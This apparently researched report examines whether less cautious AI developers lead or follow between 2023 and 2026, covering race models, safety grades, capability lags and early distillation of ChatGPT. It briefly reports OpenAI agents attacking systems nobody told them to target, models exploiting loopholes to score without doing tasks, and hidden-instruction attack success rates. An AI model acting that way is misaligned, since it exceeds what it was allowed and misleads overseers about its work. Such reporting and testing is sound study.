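# Fast following and frontier pushing by less cautious AI developers, 2023 to 2026

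## Leading, following and caution: the terms and the claim under test

Developers of large AI models compete to build systems that write better software, solve harder mathematics or work longer without help. A developer can try to reach a new capability first, or it can wait until a rival has shown that something works and then reproduce it, usually for less money and some months later. Between 2023 and 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a reputation for reaching new capabilities first, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had a reputation for reproducing them. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had enough computing power to try either approach.

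These companies also differ in how cautious they are, and many people in the industry fear that caution makes a developer fall behind. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the labs believe they must either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk losing control. If caution does make developers fall behind, the least cautious one should eventually lead.

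### How developers build a model, and where a follower saves

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the developer runs trillions of words of text and code through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. This takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, and may answer a question with another question.

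Post-training makes the model usable. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

The developer then prepares the model for release by testing it, adding safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, and deciding who can use it. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

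Laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments to find out which recipe works, rather than on the final training run, as *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. The paper is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and capability trends. A follower that already knows which recipe works can skip many of the failed experiments. It can also save in post-training by using a rival model's answers in place of examples that would otherwise take human experts or long trial and error to produce. Pre-training offers the smallest saving, unless the follower starts from somebody else's published weights and skips the stage altogether.

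Even so, following takes time and work. A laboratory that learned a rival's whole method on release day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. So they still have a lot to work out for themselves, whatever they copy.

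### Pushing, following and the channels between them

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has shown on a stated measure at a given date. Frontier pushing means reaching a capability before any other developer has shown it. Fast following means reproducing a capability within months of another developer showing it, usually at lower cost.

Companies use models internally before they sell them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, accordingly assumes that internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A follower that matches the leader's public model may therefore be further behind than the release dates suggest.

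One developer can also push and follow at once. DeepSeek invented MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But using inventions like these to reach a capability more efficiently still counts as following if another developer has already shown that capability.

Capabilities travel from one developer to another by at least five channels:

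- Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself.
- Open weights. DeepSeek built some of its small R1 variants on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published.
- Published methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
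- Staff moves. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with far less computing power, and they take what they know with them.
- The bare knowledge that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

The o1 example is the strangest of these because OpenAI shared so little. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release showed the approach could work at scale, so competitors could then focus on a confirmed target. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one man had done it.

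Epoch AI argues that how far these channels can carry a developer depends on whether they help the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, and it doubts that most of them do. Staff move in both directions, and leaders read followers' papers too. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to analyse DeepSeek's techniques after R1. Distillation is the exception because it favours the laboratory with the weaker model. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. Copying alone can at best bring a follower level with the leader, so a follower has to find something new to get ahead.

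### What counts as caution

Caution is effort put into testing, safeguards, disclosure and restraint, before and after a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a similar list: the safeguards a developer puts in place and how it tests them, how carefully it trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's internal workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. This definition is reasonable, although Dario Amodei has an interest in it because he runs Anthropic, which markets itself partly as careful.

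Outsiders cannot observe effort directly, so they rely on indicators. The easiest to check is a safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to levels of capability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds. Another indicator is a system card, the document on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests that a developer normally publishes at release. A late or missing card is a bad sign. A third is outside testing, which shows whether anyone without a stake in the product examined it. The hardest to establish is whether the safeguards work, because somebody has to attack them to find out.

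These indicators can give conflicting results for the same developer. A company can write a good framework or system card and ignore it. That is why Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to adopt the idea. But that same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to target, so the company's working safeguards looked careless despite its careful pledge on outside testing.

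Indicators of caution also conflict when a developer publishes a model's weights. Any researcher can then test the model, but any user can strip out its safeguards. Calling a developer "less cautious" therefore means little without specifying the indicator.

### The claim that the least cautious developer wins

The claim under test is that the least cautious developer wins a race. Its best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

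Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

So capability plus risk taken decides the winner. Two teams illustrate the popular claim, each scored as its capability minus its safety. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.7 scores 0.1. A weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2 scores 0.4 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

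But the most capable team wins in the paper's Nash equilibrium, where teams anticipate one another and none can do better by changing its own choice alone. If two teams each know their own capability but not the other's, and each regards losing as no better than a disaster, each sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and scores 0.4. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and scores 0.2, so it loses despite taking more risk.

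The case in which all teams can see each other's capability is the closest to an industry that publishes benchmark scores. If the gap between the top two teams is Δ, the second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way makes disaster more likely, and the leader can choose a safety level at which the second team won't find it worthwhile. That level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e (for enmity) measures from 0 to 1 how much a team minds a rival's success. The second team therefore never wins, but it makes the race more dangerous by being close. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.6 keeps its safety at 0.6. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

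How much a team gains by neglecting safety depends on how much skill and resources matter. The paper represents their importance with µ, the top of the range from which it draws teams' capabilities. When µ is large, neglecting safety gains a team little and the equilibrium is safer. If Epoch AI is right that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, then µ is large for AI, and a developer with few chips should not expect to win by being careless.

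The model leaves out imitation. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a fixed capability by an independent random draw, so no team can learn from another. They mention sharing technology only as a way to reduce enmity. The race also ends with the first success, whereas Arbel and Tokson hold that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so readily that when a leader speeds up, its rivals do too. Leaving out imitation is a large omission when there are many fast followers, but it does not defeat the argument about Δ. If anything, it strengthens the argument, since copying is the most obvious way for the gap to shrink.

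Falling behind may also make a developer careless, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race influenced their choices, and unsafe development was attractive as a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their measured taste for risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for position and earlier events in the game. These results are exploratory and come from a game, so they may not apply to companies.

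Amodei (2026) disputes the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that developers would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

### Three hypotheses and four questions

If less cautious developers lead, new capabilities should tend to appear first at companies that do badly on the indicators, and careful companies should lose ground over time.

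Another is that they copy the leaders and stay some months behind, without changing when the leaders train and release their models.

Less cautious developers may instead trail closely and speed up the leaders. In that case, they seldom reach anything first, but a leader with a rival close behind shortens its testing, brings a release forward or loosens its own rules. This is the Δ argument with copying added.

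Benchmark scores can count against the idea that careless developers lead, but they cannot separate the other two hypotheses, since in both the less cautious developer sits in second place or lower. Only the leader's conduct can do that. Four questions therefore apply to every case:

1. Who had the capability first?
2. By which channel did the other developer get it?
3. How long did that take?
4. What did the leader then do?

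The last question is the hardest to answer, because a company that releases early rarely says a rival made it do so, and one that does blame a rival may be making excuses.

"How long" can also mean two things. Calendar lag is the time since a leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today. They differ because copying helps a follower a lot when it is far behind, but less as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would have to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slower.

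*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this difference, using a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the model explains how such a difference could arise but is not independent evidence of its size.

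## Who led, who trailed, and by how many months

The least careful AI developers have set almost none of the records for general capability since 2023, which suggests that carelessness has not put developers ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken turns in the lead, with one possible exception that lasted four weeks. The same three companies rank highest on the best-known scorecard of caution.

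### The record-holders

A benchmark is a standard test, such as a set of mathematics problems or programming tasks. No single benchmark can measure progress over all three years, because models soon go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines dozens of benchmarks, using a method also found in exam design. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), Epoch AI estimates two numbers for each benchmark: the capability a model needs to score 50%, and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then rates each model at the capability that best fits its available scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

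These are the main record-setters, with scores from Epoch AI's table of May 2026 where it lists them:

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.96 |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | – |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | – |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.27 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 |
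| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.45 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.19 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.89 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.73 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.35 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161 |

The last score comes from a later edition of the index, in which Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shared the top place, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195*.

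GPT-4 held the lead for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

The possible exception is xAI. Its Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, scores 147.43 in Epoch AI's table, 0.16 points above o3. By those scores, xAI held the record until GPT-5 came out 29 days later, unless o3-pro, a stronger version of o3 that OpenAI had already released, was ahead of both. But such a small margin means very little, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Grok 4 runs from about 144 to 154. Most of the other records in the table were also broken by less than the width of their error bars, so the index is good for identifying the leading group but rather bad for identifying the leader in a particular month.

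The thin margins matter because, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a small gap between the top two teams makes the leader less safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.3 Codex by 0.74 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro then beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.10. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, each margin equals less than a month of progress. The best open-weight models were about 8 points back. Each leader's nearest rival has usually been another leader, so if anyone is hurrying the leaders, it is probably other leaders first.

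### How careful the leaders and followers are

Grades on caution usually come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, publishes the index partly to embarrass companies into doing better. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

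| Developer | Country | Place and grade | Weights of its strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 1st, C+ (2.66) | Closed |
| OpenAI | US | 2nd, C (2.28) | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | US | 3rd, C (2.01) | Closed |
| Meta | US | 4th, above F | Closed since 2026, open before |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 5th or 6th, above F | Open |
| Alibaba | China | 5th or 6th, above F | Closed, with open models below them |
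| xAI | US | 7th, F (0.65) | Closed |
| DeepSeek | China | 8th, F (0.47) | Open |
| Mistral | France | 9th, F | Partly open |

The scores run from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. They come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and, for the two failing scores, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The three companies with nearly all the records also have the three best grades. If the experts had assigned grades at random, there would have been a 1 in 84 chance of this happening. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the least careful developer leads.

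This doesn't show that caution helps. Rich companies can afford both large training runs and large safety teams, and nine companies are too few to separate the effect of caution from the effect of money. Mistral counts as careless on this scorecard, but it also has far less computing power than the leaders. xAI is more informative because it had the computing power and still got an F, but it is only one company.

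The ranking is also less clear among the leaders. Anthropic has the best grade, but none of its models set an ECI record between June 2024 and June 2026, while OpenAI set most of them. Somebody who believes that caution slows developers down could reasonably point to those two years. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Anthropic never competed for the top of the reasoning benchmarks because it was making Claude the default tool for programmers.

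There are also good reasons to distrust the grades, which reward companies for publishing documents and answering questionnaires. According to Fortune (2025), only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. The institute says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety work, and eWeek warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, objects that the top company, Anthropic, was also facing questions about whether its technology had helped to target a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic came first even though the institute's own reviewers raised that reported link.

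The grades also use evidence only up to early June 2026, so OpenAI's second place does not account for the agents that attacked outside computer systems that summer.

Tests of the models' behaviour produce a different order. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measures how often models exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google did best on another Gray Swan test, in which attackers hide instructions in the material a model reads. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, against 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. These rankings can differ from the Safety Index because the tests measure results, while the index mostly measures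 effort. But calling the three leaders "the cautious developers" groups together companies that differ a lot.

### Whether trailing makes developers careless

If trailing makes developers careless, we can learn little from the followers' low grades about whether cutting corners works. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, gives weaker evidence that trailing has this effect than its title suggests.

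Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. They competed in pairs, with each player running a company. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of game money.

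A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. In one version of the game the maximum probability was 90%, so a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% chance of losing everything. In the other versions the maximum was 60% or 10%.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. For example, players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The exploratory result about falling behind is shaky too. In the two most detailed statistical models, players who were further ahead chose unsafe development less often if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this relationship was statistically significant in only one model (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 in the other).

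For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated relationship is slightly reversed, so being ahead is associated with more unsafe play. In a simpler model that ignores these combinations, being ahead is also associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the result is not significant by the usual standard. Winners chose unsafe development more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe development is faster in the game.

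The finding that players tended to copy an opponent's carelessness held up much better. When the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a previously safe player would switch to it were about 80 to 90% higher. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that even this is an association and not a proven cause. Han's part of the work had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Safety Index.

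The experiment weakly supports the idea that trailing makes people careless, and gives somewhat better support to the idea that having a careless rival makes them careless. That second idea matters more for the hypothesis that close followers hurry the leaders.

Falling behind does not seem to make companies careless in any simple way. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026, but Meta rose from sixth to fourth over the same period, although it was trailing too. Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, scored 155.11, about two months behind the best American models.

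### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates put the followers three to ten months behind. The estimates differ partly because analysts compare different groups of models and partly because they measure the lag differently.

Epoch AI has compared the best open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. It put the open models' average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period from January 2026. Epoch AI also compared countries and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

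Government testers tend to look at narrower skills. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* (2026) gives CAISI's scores as 46% for DeepSeek, 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The comment also gives the benchmark team's own score for GPT-5.5, which is 85%. CAISI's set-up seems to produce lower scores, so DeepSeek's 46% can't be compared directly with public leaderboard scores to estimate a lag in months.

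The article above that comment, from the group that runs the WeirdML benchmark, has the most careful method of the lot. It sets a series of thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually at every 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

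The authors found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months on eight private ones. They suspect that open-weight developers train on the public questions, or at least on very similar tasks, which makes their models look better than they are. They think the lag on real work is probably larger still, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

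The private figure may be too high for other reasons. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. One new open-weight model can also close several gaps at once, including some that opened long before the leader reached the new model's level. A commenter objected that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had produced a data point of ten months. The reply was that the model was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that had lasted ten months. The resulting average therefore measures something slightly different from Epoch AI's.

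Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the excitement over each new release is overblown. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he puts the gap at a steady six months or so and expects six to nine months in future. He advocates for open models, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the gap.

Later in 2026 the estimates rose a little. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and a later Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, based on comparing Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap could reach nine months as chips and model outputs become harder to get, but doesn't say who calculated that figure. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that also covers AI, gives a gap of six and a half months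 for Chinese models across dozens of tests, about half of what it says researchers would expect from computing power alone (about 13 months).

### Why 8 points can mean four months or six

Epoch AI's figures for how far open-weight models trail closed ones seem to contradict each other. It reports a lag of four months, but its average gap of 8 points, with the frontier moving at about 15 points a year, implies a lag of 0.53 years, or 6.4 months.

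The division treats progress as steady, but a company's public score stays the same until it releases something better. The alternative is to take the follower's score and look up when a leader first reached that level.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60. The first model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 with 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 lagged by 5.0 months.

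When Kimi K2.6 was released, it was 6.13 points behind the record, GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.73. Dividing that gap by the record's monthly rate of increase gives a lag of 4.9 months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The gap grew to 7.75 points and the calculated lag to 6.2 months, although Kimi K2.6 had not changed. Counting back to when the record first reached Kimi K2.6's score still gave a lag of about five months.

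The two methods also round differently. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, which is 1.85 points below Gemini 3 Pro. No other released model had exactly that score, so reading across measures the lag from Gemini 3 Pro, which is 5.0 months. This ignores the 1.85-point gap, which is worth about a month and a half at the usual pace. Counting from GPT-5, the last record that Kimi K2.6 had beaten, gives a stricter figure of 8.4 months. The true lag is somewhere between the two, which is why scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines.

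A five-month lag is still longer than Epoch AI's average of four. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a lag of 5.7 months measured the same way, so the average must include models with shorter lags or allow a looser match between scores. A looser match is defensible when the error bars are this wide. Kimi K2.6's lag falls to 4.3 months if it counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points higher.

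The choice of index can affect the estimated lag even more than the method of calculation. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.53, which put the model 5.3 months behind by reading across and 6.1 by trend lines. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, it was 1.5 months behind by the first method and 2.9 by the second. Tests of software agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, according to scaling01, and Kimi K3 is strong in those areas. Both indexes can be right about what they measure, but a headline that Chinese models are six weeks behind needs to specify the tasks involved.

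These figures are all calendar lags, which look backward. A forward-looking estimate measures how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scaling01's trend lines give 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 months for Chinese developers as a whole. These forecasts differ slightly from the catch-up time defined earlier because they allow the leaders to keep advancing and the followers to keep learning from them. They are still longer than the calendar lag, as Gan's model would predict.

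### Why the gap opens and closes

The lag both grew and shrank over the three years, which helps explain why people looking at the same models disagree about whether it is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it moves in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap until the next advance.

They divide the record into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the first, developers mainly made models bigger. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on their composite in 2023, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The second era, of reasoning models, began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it 8.5 months later. The third era, of models that work as agents with a computer, began by their dating with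 Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each catch-up takes half as long as the one before. This result depends on where they chose to start each of their three eras. They started the third with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks. An open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the third era started with GPT-5.2, the last catch-up would be less than a third shorter than the one before, rather than half as long.

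They also measure how long followers take to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have moved on. Followers can get faster at this while staying just as far behind the newest model. This may be why the WeirdML group, which tracks the frontier as it moves, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. The cycle account explains that low point well, because R1 arrived soon after a new kind of model had appeared, before the leaders had developed it far.

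*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) finds a clearer narrowing, but measures it in points, not months. It uses data from LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, then vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the twentieth by 61% and over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top also rose to 2.4 times what it had been, so the narrowing is not just the effect of leading developers adding many near-identical models to the ranking.

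Raman and colleagues also found that developers improve most where they are weakest. If a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in one category, such as coding, its next model tended to gain 4.8 points more there. That looks a lot like following, but it would also happen if weaknesses were easier to fix than strengths are to extend, and they do not claim that the leaderboard causes it. Votes are also a limited measure, because once most models answer everyday questions well, voters may struggle to see a difference that would be obvious on a hard research problem.

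### Models that outsiders cannot use

All of these estimates count from the date a leader shows or releases a model, which can be months after the leader has it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected partners. The public got only a related model, Claude Fable 5, and not until June.

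Measuring only against models on general sale can understate how far a developer trails. Converting from Anthropic's own scale, scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April, it was 6.1 points behind the best model on general sale and about 9.4 points behind Mythos. At the trend rate of ECI growth, those gaps equal 4.9 and 7.5 months.

Mythos would have put Anthropic first in the table of records in April, two months before Claude Fable 5 did. A company that holds a model back can therefore look slower than it is, which makes the table slightly unfair to cautious developers.

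The distortion probably doesn't cancel out, because followers probably wait less time before releasing. According to scaling01, American laboratories test much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month to the real gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, the public waited 114 days for Fable, about half as long as it waited for GPT-4. These delays can make the gap look too small at any given date, but if they have shortened since 2023, they can't explain why followers seem to be catching up faster.

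### Open-weight, Chinese and less cautious developers

Most of the estimates above are for open-weight models or for Chinese ones. Neither group is the same as the less cautious developers.

The leading developers also publish the weights of some models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.79, in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored 150.00. Google has its open Gemma models. These open models trail the frontier because their owners keep the stronger models for sale, so they don't show what a less cautious developer can achieve.

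Not all Chinese developers publish their best models either. Alibaba sells access to its largest Qwen models and gives away others. Chinese developers also differ in caution. DeepSeek fails the Safety Index, while Z.ai and Alibaba pass and rank above xAI. The institute found no published safety framework from any of the three Chinese companies. Moonshot, which made the most capable Chinese model of mid-2026, is not among the nine companies in the index, so a judgment that it is less cautious has to rest on other evidence, such as Kimi K3's results on cyber tasks.

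Most of these figures don't separately measure the less cautious American developers. Comparisons of open and closed models group xAI with the leaders because it keeps the weights of its main models closed, and comparisons of countries group it with the other American developers. Meta also became a closed developer in this sense in 2026, when it stopped publishing the weights of its best model. A lag of four or seven months therefore describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai fairly well, but the only guide to xAI and Meta, the two careless or once-careless developers with enough chips to lead, is their own release history.

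## The cheap imitations of ChatGPT in 2023

In the spring of 2023, university researchers made chatbots that sounded much like ChatGPT and cost a few hundred dollars each to build. These had copied ChatGPT's style but very little of its knowledge, so the many people who concluded that anyone could now catch up with OpenAI were wrong. But distillation, the method used to build the chatbots, later worked much better.

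### The LLaMA leak

To do this, the researchers needed a base model, meaning one that has finished pre-training but not post-training. Meta supplied one in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The biggest version was roughly level with the best models that Google and DeepMind had described a year earlier, so Meta was following too. Training it took about three weeks on 2,048 chips, which few universities could have paid for.

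Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, but about a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Meta and sells access to closed models, called the release part of a "race to the bottom" in how freely developers distribute models.

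Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were harsher. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), they told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected LLaMA's weights to spread and appeared not to have assessed the risk properly. They complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. That comparison is slightly unfair, since a base model isn't trained to refuse requests. They had a stronger complaint about disclosure, because they found little in Meta's documents about preventing abuse and much more in what OpenAI had published on GPT-4.

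Meta's looser release did not put it ahead of OpenAI. It gave everyone else something to build on.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA could continue a text but was bad at following instructions. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Willison called this its biggest weakness. Researchers at Stanford fixed it within weeks by training LLaMA on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT.

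Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began *Alpaca* with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003 as examples and had it write more, until they had 52,000. OpenAI charged less than $500 for this. They then trained the smallest LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight chips, which cost less than $100.

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, the model that had generated its training data, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This was a weak test, because the students were judging their own model, mostly on everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. They acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca said the capital of Tanzania was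 Dar es Salaam, which had not been the capital since 1974.

The famous price of under $600 also leaves out the cost of the base model. Alpaca's training took 24 chip-hours, but Meta had used 82,432, about 3,400 times as many, to train the LLaMA model it was built on. At the hourly price Stanford paid, Meta's training would have cost up to $340,000. Neither figure includes what OpenAI spent on developing the teacher model.

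At the end of March, a team from several universities released Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. The team claimed that Vicuna achieved "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

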